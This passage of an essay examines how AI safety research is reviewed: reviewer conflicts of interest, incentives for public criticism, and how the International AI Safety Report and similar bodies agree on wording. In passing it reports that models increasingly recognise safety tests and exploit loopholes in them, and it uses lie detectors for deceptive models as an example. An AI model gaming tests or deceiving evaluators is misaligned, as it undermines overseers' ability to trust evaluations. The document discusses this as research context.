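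The exception for unique authors would also cause trouble. It works for the IPCC because most climate scientists can be replaced by another. Some AI safety agendas have ten researchers or fewer, so everyone who understands the work might qualify for the exception.

### What the remedies cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and institutions differ in how much they make public. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts experts' individual forms in a searchable database, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. For a field review, a short note beside each entry would be more useful than a general warning at the front. The one for Lantern might read: "The reviewer shared an office with Lantern's founder until 2024 and has applied for a grant from its main funder. She thinks this may have raised her grade by half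 a point." Her guess could be wrong, but readers can use it as a first estimate of the bias. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since a reviewer may not want to disclose a friendship or a job application, and the other person may not want it disclosed either.

Recusal removes a reviewer's influence over a particular grade, but somebody else has to be able to do the grading. The five grants that Sempere left out of his retrospective accounted for almost a fifth of the money, and his readers got no assessment of them.

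The number of agendas left without a reviewer grows quickly as ties become more common. Suppose three reviewers cover 70 agendas, and each steps aside from any agenda they have ties to. If each has ties to 30 percent of the agendas, chosen independently, all three will step aside from 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, which is about two agendas. If each has ties to 80 percent, all three will step aside from 0.8³, or 51 percent, which is about 36 agendas. The number would probably be higher in practice, because reviewers who share a funder tend to have ties to the same groups.

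A review can keep more of its experts by reserving recusal for the strongest ties, such as a current salary, a large shareholding, a close relative or a pending application. It can also limit the number of people with ties instead of excluding them all. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested allowing no more than three experts with industry ties in each of the panel's working groups, with companies giving most of their advice through a separate council. A cap preserves some inside knowledge but makes it harder for one interest to dominate.

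Outside reviewers have fewer ties to the field but need more time. In the earlier example, one stranger's error was 4 and the friend's was 2. If three unbiased strangers made their mistakes independently, their average would have an error of 4/3, or about 1.3, which is lower than the friend's, but they would take three times as many hours. Somebody also has to pay them, and if Coefficient Giving does, the payment will give them a tie to the field.

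Outside reviewers may also need access that only the organization under review can give. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently on agreed topics, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

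Even narrow redactions can remove a lot of important evidence. When METR estimated in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves readers to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Wanting to keep such access also gives an assessor a new tie to the developer, similar to hoping for another grant from a funder.

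A field reviewer who sees private documents could adopt similar terms. The group under review could correct facts and remove real secrets, but could not veto the grade or delay it beyond a fixed date. The reviewer should say roughly what the group removed and whether the grade depends on it.

The best way to handle rival agendas is to pair reviewers who disagree. A review could ask one person who believes in Lantern's approach and one who doubts it to grade the same papers separately, then write down where they disagree and what result would change their minds. This would double the reviewing hours, not counting the time spent discussing disagreements. It can also make a lopsided dispute look even. If nine out of ten specialists think an approach has failed, the review should report that instead of giving both sides equal space.

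Pairing reviewers with opposing views does not address a conflict of interest that they share. An interpretability researcher and a control researcher may disagree about almost everything, but if both depend on Coefficient Giving for funding, neither has much reason to criticise how it chooses its grants. When a review covers those choices, at least one of the pair should be someone who has never taken its money and does not expect to, such as a tenured academic in another field or a retired grantmaker.

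## Getting researchers to criticize each other's work in public

Some people keep quiet about bad research because they fear losing a grant, but many simply dislike arguments, as Larks admitted he did. In his 2021 review he complained that the growth of AI safety had brought in a lot of low-quality work, including many papers whose message was "just use ML [machine learning] to learn ethics". He thought ordinary peer review was extremely bad at dealing with such papers. Nearly everyone ignored them, which he called a "conspiracy of silence" and considered normal in most sciences.

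Larks saw several problems with ignoring weak papers. They could use up scarce funding and give the field a bad name, which would put off good researchers. Ignoring them also works only if everybody can recognise them, and his experience suggested that not everybody can. Several times he had found that people he respected took seriously work he considered clearly pointless. He had also heard people he respected argue persuasively that work he admired was very bad, but only by chance. A newcomer with fewer friends in the field might never have heard these opinions.

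He then said that he would mostly go along with the silence. He disliked acting alone and described himself as "somewhat selfishly conflict-averse", so he broke with the convention only by admitting that it existed. His review contains criticism, some of it sharp, but when he described a paper without comment, readers could not tell whether he had no objection or had chosen not to mention one.

### What a critic pays

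Honest criticism is what economists call a public good, because everyone can use it whether or not they helped to produce it. Suppose a researcher called Maya discovers that the lie detectors from the invented project Lantern fail on larger models. She needs 50 hours to write this up properly. Thirty newcomers would otherwise have spent 40 hours each building on the detectors, so her article would save them 1,200 hours. Maya saves nothing, because she already knows about the problem. If she also sees a 10 percent chance that the article will cost her a $100,000 grant, she would be giving up an expected $10,000 and 50 hours of work to help strangers. If five other people have noticed the same problem, each can hope that somebody else will speak first.

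A public critique can realistically take fifty hours to write. A small group of volunteers sharing the pseudonym Omega spent at least that long on a critique of one organisation, Redwood Research, in 2023. The risk to the critic's career is harder to estimate, but it may be growing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI companies increasingly do safety research themselves. Someone who criticises a company's safety work may therefore be criticising one of a handful of possible employers.

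Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have given one of the few public accounts of how publishing such criticism affects the critics personally. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that the study of existential risk, threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, lacked a rigorous and safe methodology. Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written and said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They had disagreed with people about whether to publish it, and about whether funders in effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of AI safety's early money, would stop supporting them and their institutions.

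This account gives only one side. Some of the people who advised against publishing may have thought the paper was wrong, and Cremer describes a fear of losing funding rather than an actual loss. Another member of the movement later called it unusually open to criticism and asked which other critics had suffered serious personal consequences. That is a fair question, but a short list of examples would prove little, because it would leave out people who were too frightened to publish.

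### The case for silence

Larks gave two advantages of ignoring weak work: it takes little effort and annoys nobody. The effort saved can be large. If Maya spends 50 hours refuting a paper that would have wasted one hour for each of ten readers, the field loses a net 40 hours. Most bad papers probably have few readers, and it is best to ignore them.

Criticism can also end a good idea too early. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, worried that the volunteers' way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad, especially early on. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects because they expected the projects to fail. If the projects had failed, he wrote, those people could have made much the same criticisms as Redwood's critics. A public attack may also be hard on individuals, which is why Sempere kept most of his verdicts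 on grant recipients private.

An unfair critic also has the advantage that a misleading accusation may take an hour to write but a week to answer. A group of four could lose a month's research that way.

These are good reasons to leave a small group or a six-month-old idea alone, but they are weaker when an organisation has spent millions of dollars over several years. The volunteers chose to examine only organisations with more than $10 million in funding. They calculated that $10 million would pay for 33 years of one person's work at a generous $300,000 a year, and thought that was enough to expect either a success or a failure that taught people something.

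### How often scientists criticise each other

In immunology, at least, researchers rarely disagree with each other in print. *The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl, 2015) covers 15,731 articles that the *Journal of Immunology* published between 1998 and 2007. Immunologists sorted 15,000 citations by hand, marking a citation as negative if it reported a disagreement, an inconsistency or a failure to reproduce a result. A computer program then used these examples to sort all 762,355 citations in the articles.

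Only 2.4 percent of the citations were negative. The average article cited about 48 works and disagreed with about one of them. About 7 percent of the cited papers were criticized at least once. A smaller manual check of mathematics papers found a similar share of negative citations, 1.7 percent.

These numbers do not prove that scientists hold back. Many citations only credit someone for a fact or a method, and nobody knows how many of the cited papers deserved criticism. The program may also have missed some politely worded objections. More usefully, the study found that critics tended to work in the same discipline as the people they criticised, and to be their former co-authors or co-authors of their co-authors, but were less likely to work within 150 miles of them. Catalini and colleagues suggest that nearby scientists may work on unrelated subjects, or may find it awkward to attack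 a local colleague in print and so raise their objections in person.

If awkwardness is the reason, it should be a bigger problem in AI safety, where many of the people who understand each other's work also share offices. In 2023 Redwood ran a large office in Berkeley that its main funder and several other safety groups also used. The volunteers reported that about ten people had mentioned pressure there to conform or defer to others, for instance over lunch. Criticising Redwood would have been less risky for someone outside that office, but they would also have known less about it.

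Criticism did the immunologists little harm. Catalini and colleagues found that criticised papers had about as many citations as similar uncriticised ones for years, and fell slightly behind only after eight years or more. The criticised papers also tended to be prominent, since people have to read a paper before they can object to it. This offers safety researchers only limited comfort, because a negative citation usually disputes one finding in one sentence, while a negative verdict on a whole agenda could influence the funder that pays for most of it.

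### Signed reviews

Referees seem much more willing to let people read their criticism than to put their names to it. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) studied five Elsevier journals that started publishing the referees' reports on accepted papers. Publishing the reports had no significant overall effect on people's willingness to review, their recommendations or how long they took. Referees could choose whether to be named, but only 8.1 percent agreed.

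Referees who signed their reviews made noticeably more positive recommendations. They decided whether to sign after finishing the review, so Bravo and colleagues think that those who had written something kind were probably more willing to put their names to it. The result therefore does not show that signing makes referees kinder, but anyone who reads only signed reviews will get too favourable an impression of what referees think.

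Older studies differ on how many reviewers will sign their reviews. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* describes one in which 76 percent agreed to sign and another in which 75 percent favoured anonymity. Part of the difference may be the audience, because signing a review sent to the author is easier than letting a journal print it. In the first study, signed reviews were better and more courteous, but they took longer and recommended publication more often.

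There is weaker evidence that a signature changes what reviewers write about. *The academic impact of Open Science* cites a survey of only 12 reviewers in software engineering, most of whom expected their reviews to be more "bland and cautious" if they were not anonymous. They expected to concentrate on technical faults and avoid saying whether the work was new or interesting. It also cites a study in which rules about naming reviewers made no appreciable difference to how much they hedged. But if the software engineers are typical, signed field reviews will tend not to say whether the work was worth doing, which is the judgment donors need most.

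### The critiques of Redwood and Conjecture

The 2023 critiques are the best test so far of anonymous criticism in AI safety. Their two main authors, one of them a technical safety researcher, wanted newcomers to hear complaints that usually circulated in private.

Redwood was a nonprofit that had received about $21 million since 2021, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The critics thought its research was underwhelming for the money. They blamed a lack of senior machine-learning researchers, and complained about staff burnout and Redwood's close ties to its funder. Their main example of disappointing research was a project to train a language model never to write a passage in which someone got hurt. Redwood had already admitted that the project fell well short. The critics called this unsurprising, because other researchers had failed to solve similar problems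 for almost a decade.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, thanked the critics and agreed that Redwood was producing too little. He thought its worst mistake was growing too fast. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him about this several times, and he now believed he had been wrong to go ahead. These private warnings had not changed his mind in time, and someone considering a job at Redwood would have had no way of knowing about them.

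Thomas denied that the team had misunderstood the state of the field, saying it had read the literature and consulted experts before starting the failed project. Steinhardt thought the problem was well chosen, but that some of the later delay came from the team not knowing the literature, including a few weeks it spent stuck on what turned out to be a standard difficulty. His comments also led some of the critics to think better of one of Redwood's leaders as a researcher. The discussion under the critique was probably more informative than the critique.

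The second critique, of Conjecture, went worse. The London company, founded in 2021, had raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors. The critics called most of its published research low quality, advised people to look for work elsewhere, and opposed further funding until it had dealt with their concerns. They also accused the company and its chief executive of misrepresenting themselves to funders and officials, but could not give details because their sources wanted confidentiality.

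Conjecture called the document a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. It agreed that its research output had been weak and noted that it had already said so publicly. But it objected that it could not reply properly because the critics had hidden the details of private conversations. It also accused the critics of relying mostly on confidential discussions, though they said more than 90 percent of the document was based on public information and their own impressions.

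The two critiques suggest that anonymity works much better for criticizing research than for questioning honesty. Readers can check whether Conjecture's papers are weak by reading them, so it makes little difference who wrote the critique, but for the claims about its honesty they have to trust unnamed people quoting other unnamed people. One commenter who was friendly towards the series found the second critique more judgemental than the first, and felt that ordinary forum users could not settle the personal accusations.

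### What an anonymous survey could show

A survey might reveal how much criticism researchers are holding back. AE Studio, the company whose papers the Shallow Review mistitled, announced an anonymous one in *Survey for alignment researchers!* and ran it in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 people responded. The company has since written that most alignment researchers agree that no agenda has yet produced a way to make advanced AI safe. That opinion is bleak, but it doesn't single out anyone's work, and Gavin's editorial about the field is nearly as bleak even though he signed it.

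The survey was anonymous, so it has no signed answers to compare. A better test would be to ask researchers to rate a dozen named agendas out of 10, and to tell a random half of them that their names would appear beside their ratings. If ratings typically varied by about 2 points, 125 people would be enough to estimate the difference between the halves to within roughly 0.7 points, which is precise enough to show whether politeness was adding a full point to published ratings. The organisers would also have to report how many people in the signed half refused to answer, since the harshest critics would be the most likely to drop out.

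### Protecting and paying critics

Anonymity leaves readers unable to judge the critic. Omega's members warned readers that they might be biased or have something to gain. They often could not say that they had seen something themselves without revealing who they were. *Against anonymous hit pieces*, a response to the series, argued that people have a right to face their accusers, and that a bad-faith critic would behave much as Omega did. It suggested that a small panel of trusted people could check an anonymous critic's credentials, funding and biases. A commenter noticed that its author had apparently created a new account to post it, and wrote that if people wanted to hide their identity even when criticising anonymous critics, the fear of speaking openly was worse than expected.

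The panel is a good idea, and journal editors already do something similar for referees, but it could easily reveal too much. Suppose it announces that Maya specialises in lie detection, has never worked for Lantern or a competitor, and has no grant from Lantern's main funder. If 5 percent of the field's 1,100 or so full-time workers specialise in lie detection, she is one of 55 people. If 60 percent of those have never worked for Lantern or a competitor, and 30 percent of the remainder have no such grant, only about ten people fit the description. So the panel should say little more than that it has checked the critic and found no serious conflict. Its members should also come from outside AI safety, so that Maya doesn't have to give her name to someone who might later hire her.

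Publishing criticism can be hard even under a pseudonym. One of the volunteers wrote in *Omega's shortform*, a page of brief notes, that the days after the Conjecture critique had been "pretty tough". The volunteer suspected that commenters would have phrased things differently if the critics had used their real names. In the same discussion, a reader said they had considered writing up their own substantial concerns about Conjecture. Seeing the critique published might have encouraged that reader, or the response to it might have put them off.

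Showing a draft to the people it criticises takes little effort and catches mistakes. Omega's members did this with their critiques of both Redwood and Conjecture. After Conjecture replied, they softened the tone, removed two details, printed the reply in full and logged their changes. Without the log, readers of the final version could not tell whether the critics had corrected an error or given in to pressure. An organisation that sees a draft can still ignore the criticisms it dislikes. A commenter was surprised that Thomas had seen the Redwood critique in advance but said nothing about Redwood's lack of senior staff or ties to its funder. Sharing a draft, even with friends, also exposes the critic to pressure before publication, as Cremer and Kemp discovered.

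Paying critics would at least cover their time. At $100 an hour, the 50 hours spent on the Redwood critique would have cost $5,000, or about one dollar for every $4,200 that Redwood had received. There was some demand for more critiques. According to comments collected on Omega's page, someone at Manifund, the funding website, asked for the group's opinion of Apollo Research before deciding on a grant, and another reader was sorry that the series had not continued. Manifund's offer to Larks included a possible bounty for reviews he had already written. Critics paid this way write before they know who will pay them, so they have less reason to please a particular funder.

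Paying critics does less to overcome the other deterrents. A $5,000 fee will not persuade someone who thinks that publishing a critique has at least a 5 percent chance of losing them a $100,000 grant. Paying critics to find faults also biases their reviews toward the negative. When some readers asked why Omega's members wrote critiques instead of balanced evaluations, the members replied that organisations already advertise their own strengths. One reader objected that critics should give their honest overall impression rather than exaggerate in the opposite direction to compensate. The reader was right, because two exaggerations are harder to correct for than one. A funder should pay for a review whatever it concludes, and should leave reviews of its own grants to somebody else.

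### Admitting failure

Researchers can also criticise their own work. They know it best, offend nobody else, and are believable because they have little reason to invent a failure. Google DeepMind did this when it published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool. Writing up a failure is also fairly quick. Redwood's critics estimated that a write-up takes 10 to 20 percent of a project's time.

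Even so, much of Redwood's research never appeared in public, and the critics suspected this was partly because it was not very good. Larks noticed a similar reluctance when he asked organisations whether anyone important had joined or left. They were far more willing to tell him about arrivals than departures.

When people do publish their mistakes, they may choose the wrong ones. Conjecture's retrospective concluded that the company had spent too much effort making its work readable and polished, but its critics had found many of the same posts difficult to understand. Although Conjecture was candid, it could not see its own posts as a stranger would, so its retrospective was no substitute for an outside review.

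Funders could make such admissions less risky by asking for them. A grant might include a few thousand dollars for a report on what did not work, with a promise that the contents would not count against the next application. The promise would be hard to keep, since grantmakers cannot forget what they have read. But they could still treat a clear account of a failure as better evidence of competence than no account at all.

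### Asking for a second choice

Larks asked organisations which other group they would fund, which gave him their opinions of other people's work without asking anyone to attack it. The Long-Term Future Fund was by far the most common answer, followed by the general suggestion to fund something that seemed short of money.

Larks admitted that the answers might be biased towards well-known groups with many friends in the field. Some organisations refused to name anyone. He thought he should have promised to publish only the combined results, which might have persuaded more of them to answer. His friends were probably more willing to reply, so the results may also overrepresent their opinions.

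The winner was also a fund. An organisation could name it to support good research without choosing between colleagues, so politeness may also explain some of the votes. The question is even less useful for finding bad work. If nobody names Lantern, everyone may think poorly of it, few people may have heard of it, or it may be everyone's second favourite.

A reviewer could separate some of these explanations by also asking which organisations each respondent knows well enough to judge. Suppose 12 respondents know Lantern's work well and none of them chooses it, while three know Plumbline, the newer group, and two of them choose it. A simple count would put Plumbline only two votes ahead, but the respondents who know both groups' work prefer Plumbline. Lantern's lack of votes isn't enough evidence of a negative verdict on its work, since the 12 respondents could each have a different favourite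 without thinking badly of the rest.

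## Writing an assessment that many experts and governments can accept

Maya, the invented critic of Lantern's lie detectors, can publish whatever she believes if she is willing to accept the consequences. The *International AI Safety Report* has more than 100 contributors who disagree about much of its subject, so the chair and the writers decide whose objections change the text. Governments nominate some of the report's advisers but cannot delete sentences from it.

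### From the summit to the final wording

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Yoshua Bengio had agreed to chair the report, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Three months later the UK government published the principles and procedures for the work. They do not explain how to choose or replace a chair.

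Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The secretariat suggests names and handles the recruiting. For the 2026 edition, the writing team had more than 30 members, including two lead writers and three chapter leads.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Under the original rules, the countries at the summit and the United Nations could each nominate one member. Nominees did not have to be independent of their governments. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists the panel members for the interim edition, who include many professors but also the UK government's chief scientific adviser and an official from the US Department of Commerce. Japan's nominee worked for Sony. The panel helped decide what the interim edition should cover and later commented on the full draft.

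Drafts of the 2026 edition went through two rounds of comments. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects, and then the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society read a combined draft. Companies did not comment on drafts of the interim edition, because Bengio had kept them out to avoid conflicts of interest. He later invited them to submit evidence, noting that they also do research on assessing and reducing the risks.

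Suppose a writer drafts the sentence "Lie detectors miss most lies told by models that know they are being tested." A specialist might point to a new paper with better results, and the writer would probably add it. A company that sells detectors might want "miss most lies" changed to "have limitations", and a panel member might worry that the sentence will alarm ministers. The writers and the chair can accept or reject each comment. Under the 2024 rules, the chair and secretariat first look for wording that the whole panel can accept. If they cannot find any, the chair decides, and a member who still disagrees can have their objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

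These detailed rules covered only the interim edition of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025, and the UK government planned to review them before any later report. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 process more briefly. The panel "provided technical feedback only", the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under Bengio's leadership, and he had ultimate responsibility for it. They do not mention a right to record a dissent, or say what would happen if Bengio and the writers disagreed, whereas in 2024 the chair had the final say.

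Britain has more influence than the other governments, but not over the wording. It commissioned the 2026 edition, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. It also supplies most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. Bengio wrote in the first two editions that the UK government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

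### How each edition marks disagreement

The UK government's rules require the writers to state clearly where experts agree and to explain "where and why" they disagree. The reasons for disagreement are often the more useful part, because they suggest what evidence could settle the argument.

The interim edition's summary of the future of AI reports that some experts thought "a slowdown of progress is by far most likely", while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or likely. A minister could not tell from this whether the experts were evenly divided or split nine to one. The passage on severe risks is better, since it explains that researchers often disagree because they have different expectations about how quickly AI will improve, what society will do to limit the risks and how well those measures will work.

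The interim edition also has an annex called "Differing views", which contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and might leave policymakers believing the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover more of AI's effects on society, and considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Neither note disputes a finding about whether a safety technique works.

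Seoighe may have influenced the report's tone somewhat. The 2025 edition added a statement near the front that AI helps people and organisations to be more effective "most of the time, in most applications". The report later moved in the opposite direction on scope, when the 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

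In the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", repeating a phrase from the interim edition. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 table of contents lists an annex of dissents. Some panel members may still have been dissatisfied, since the original rules also allowed footnotes, and a member may have dropped a small objection.

The 2026 summary emphasises uncertainty more than camps of experts. Progress before 2030 could "slow or plateau", continue at its recent pace or "accelerate dramatically". The summary also uses new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts. This makes the range of outcomes easier to plan for, but a range can hide a disagreement. If ten experts all think there is a 50 percent chance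 that progress will slow, they probably need more data. If five are sure that it will slow and five are sure that it won't, the average is still 50 percent, but a minister should ask what each group thinks the other has missed.

"Consensus" may also mean only that contributors accept the report as a fair summary of the evidence, even if they doubt some of its sentences. All three editions state that the report doesn't represent the views of any particular contributor or government, though the 2026 edition softened this to "does not necessarily represent".

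### What the ban on recommendations leaves open

The report has to stay neutral on policy and cannot make recommendations, but its writers can still conclude that a technique fails. The rules require them to evaluate the evidence and acknowledge its limitations, which would be hard to do without some negative conclusions.

Both the interim and 2026 editions of the report assess methods. The interim edition calls the techniques for explaining why a model produced a particular output "severely limited", and concludes that no existing technique gives a quantitative guarantee of safety. It also warns that technical tools for protecting privacy are difficult to use with large models. The 2026 edition reports that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. The report does not judge the value of any particular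 laboratory's work on explanations, which it was not asked to do.

The line between a verdict and a recommendation is less clear than the rule suggests. A writer could say any of these things about lie detectors:

- "In three studies, detectors missed more than half the lies told by models they had not seen before."
- "No published detector is reliable enough to be a developer's only protection against deception."
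- "Regulators should not accept a lie detector as proof that a model is safe."

The first sentence is a finding and the third is a recommendation. The second should also be acceptable, but it depends on a judgment about how much protection is enough, and most readers will infer the third from it. A cautious writer might stop after the first, which is accurate but leaves the minister to work out whether missing half the lies is a serious problem.

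The report has sometimes come close to making recommendations. The interim edition's conclusion invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it, and says this implies an urgent need "to put resources into understanding and addressing these risks". That is advice about spending, but it is so general that few governments would object. The ban on recommendations probably matters most for specific advice that would cost somebody money, such as making companies delay a release until they pass a particular test.

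### Other ways to agree on a text

The IPCC gives governments much more control over its most widely read documents, the summaries for policymakers. Scientists draft each summary, and government delegates then go through it line by line at a long meeting and have to agree on the wording. The scientists attend and make sure each change is consistent with the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing. If the delegates cannot agree, a government can ask to have its differing view recorded.

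This procedure makes it awkward for a government to disown the summary later, because its own delegates approved every line. It also gives each government many chances to object. Suppose each government independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a given sentence. The chance that nobody objects is then 72 percent (0.99³²) with 32 members, the size of the Expert Advisory Panel, and 14 percent (0.99¹⁹⁵) with the IPCC's 195 member governments. Real delegates negotiate, and many governments do not speak on most sentences, so these figures only illustrate why the approval meetings are slow.

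The IPCC is also more open, because it publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. The *International AI Safety Report* names its reviewers, but the UK government's rules do not require anyone to publish their comments. Without them, a reader who sees "have limitations" cannot tell whether the evidence was mixed or a company asked for softer wording. Publishing the comments and replies would be an easy improvement, though some reviewers would be less frank.

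Governments have less control over the wording of the UN panel's reports. The panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the UN, and the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It also sets the rules for membership. The panel's 40 members serve for three years and elect their own co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer.

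Governments have other ways to influence the panel. The General Assembly appoints the panel's members from a list that the UN secretary-general recommends, and it excluded military uses of AI from their work at the start. Member states can give the co-chairs their views up to twice a year, and can reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review in the session that begins in September 2027. These powers could make the panel cautious about offending governments, even though no government can alter its text. The resolution does not explain how the panel's 40 members should settle disagreements over wording. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI report, the panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreements.

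The 2026 Singapore Consensus follows a third approach. It came out of a meeting on 18 and 19 May, organised by Singapore's government. The document names three lead writers and a steering committee of 14 people. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei appear as contributors rather than outside reviewers, alongside officials from several governments. All of them contributed as individuals, so the document does not commit their employers.

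Although Casper and Mindermann do not consider the result a policy document, it goes further than the *International AI Safety Report* in telling funders and governments what to do. For openly released models, it recommends research on making models forget dangerous knowledge in a way that later training cannot reverse. It also compares safeguards and judges that careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest to remove after release. The executive summary argues that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers, which is a view about policy.

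Rival companies and countries can accept this partly because, as Casper and Mindermann argue, research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. For example, an American company and a Chinese one can both gain from a better test for dangerous abilities. It also helps that the priorities mostly call for additional research. A list of work to stop funding would put some people at a disadvantage, probably including some of the participants.

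| Document | Who settles the wording | What governments can do | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair and writers | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | None on specific policies |
| IPCC summaries for policymakers | Government delegates, with the scientists | Approve or change each line | None that prescribe policy |
| UN panel's annual report | The panel's 40 members | Appoint members, set the scope, review the mandate | None that prescribe policy |
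| Singapore Consensus | A steering committee and lead writers | Send officials, who contribute as individuals | Research priorities |

### The deadline and the missing signature

Writing of the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced early test results for a model called o3 before the report came out in January. The model did far better than any earlier one on some of the hardest tests of programming, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Bengio responded by adding a two-page note under his title as chair, ahead of the key findings.

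He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test that he and many other experts had until recently thought was out of reach. He considered the results evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He thought they could matter for several of the risks in the report, including cyberattacks and loss of control, although nobody yet knew how o3 would perform outside the tests. He also told readers to keep in mind, when reading any of the report's risk assessments, that AI had improved since the contributors wrote them.

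The note was a sensible solution, since a report that left out o3 would have been out of date on the day it appeared. Its label also let readers distinguish Bengio's opinion from the text that 96 experts had worked on together. But the experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve, and the note put one person's interpretation of the newest evidence on that question before everyone else's conclusions. A less restrained chair could use such a note to reopen an argument he had lost with the writers. Next time, a small group of writers with different views could write the note together, and either all sign it or say where they differ.

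A note at the front also goes out of date with the next unexpected development. The main text of the previous edition was 14 months old when the 2026 edition appeared. The team had published two short updates in between, which probably works better than relying on the chair to add a last-minute note.

The second difficulty was political. The United States had a member on the panel for the first two editions, Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, but it is not among the 29 countries listed in the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not explain why.

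The Trump administration may have disliked the content, or it may simply have been avoiding international commitments. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. Its opposition to the UN panel later in February fits the second explanation. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach", said that governing AI was not for the UN to dictate, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. The panel had not yet published anything, so she could not have been objecting to its findings.

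The refusal did little damage to the report scientifically. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still worked on it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta still reviewed it. A government that rejected the text could only withdraw its name, whereas under a procedure like the IPCC's it could have held up the summary or bargained for changes. But the report is meant to give governments a shared set of facts, and the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies has not accepted them.

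### The case for consensus and the case for two tracks

Bengio's main defence of the ban on recommendations is that they would make the UN panel's work very politicised, which would "pollute" its ability to provide scientific evidence. He said this at a July briefing, described in Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), when reporters asked why the panel could not recommend policies. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the members clearly had their differences but had found a shared language in the science.

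He is probably right that recommendations would make agreement harder. A Chinese official and an American executive may both accept that testers can get around a safeguard, but they are unlikely to agree on who should be allowed to sell the model. Even so, leaving out recommendations does not guarantee agreement. The panel had no power to prescribe anything, and the United States still voted against it because of who had set it up.

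The contributors also argue that the process is worthwhile even when it does not produce agreement. In the interim edition, Bengio wrote that analysing disagreements could inform policy and encourage the research needed to resolve them. That is a good defence of a report that explains its disagreements, but a weaker one of a report that only says "experts disagree". A finding that has survived objections from governments and companies with opposing interests also deserves more trust than one agreed on by a group of friends, but a sceptic would need to see the objections to be persuaded.

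AI may be a harder subject for a consensus assessment than the climate. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* summarises a session in which Bengio acknowledged that there is more scientific consensus about the climate than about AI. This makes the chair's power to end an argument more useful, because contributors might otherwise never agree on some sentences, and it makes the choice of chair more important.

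*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2024, proposed giving the scientific and political work to separate bodies. The UN would run a broad assessment with deep involvement from governments, in the hope that they would then accept its conclusions. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on advanced AI, and their report could be faster and more technical.

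The present arrangement resembles the Carnegie proposal in some ways. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. But the UN panel is a group of independent experts, so governments are less involved in its text than they would have been under that proposal. The General Assembly instead created a separate forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its report and governments discuss it. The forum's two co-chairs write their own summary of the meeting. In 2027 they will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI.

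The separation protects the scientific text from bargaining, but it also makes the text easier for governments to ignore. At the IPCC, a delegate who dislikes a finding has to argue with the scientists who wrote it, and may come to understand it better. At the Global Dialogue, a minister can praise the panel's report in a short speech without accepting any particular sentence. A simple remedy would be to ask each government which findings it disputes and why, and to publish the answers beside the unchanged report.

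## Testing whether consensus drafting softens verdicts on failing approaches

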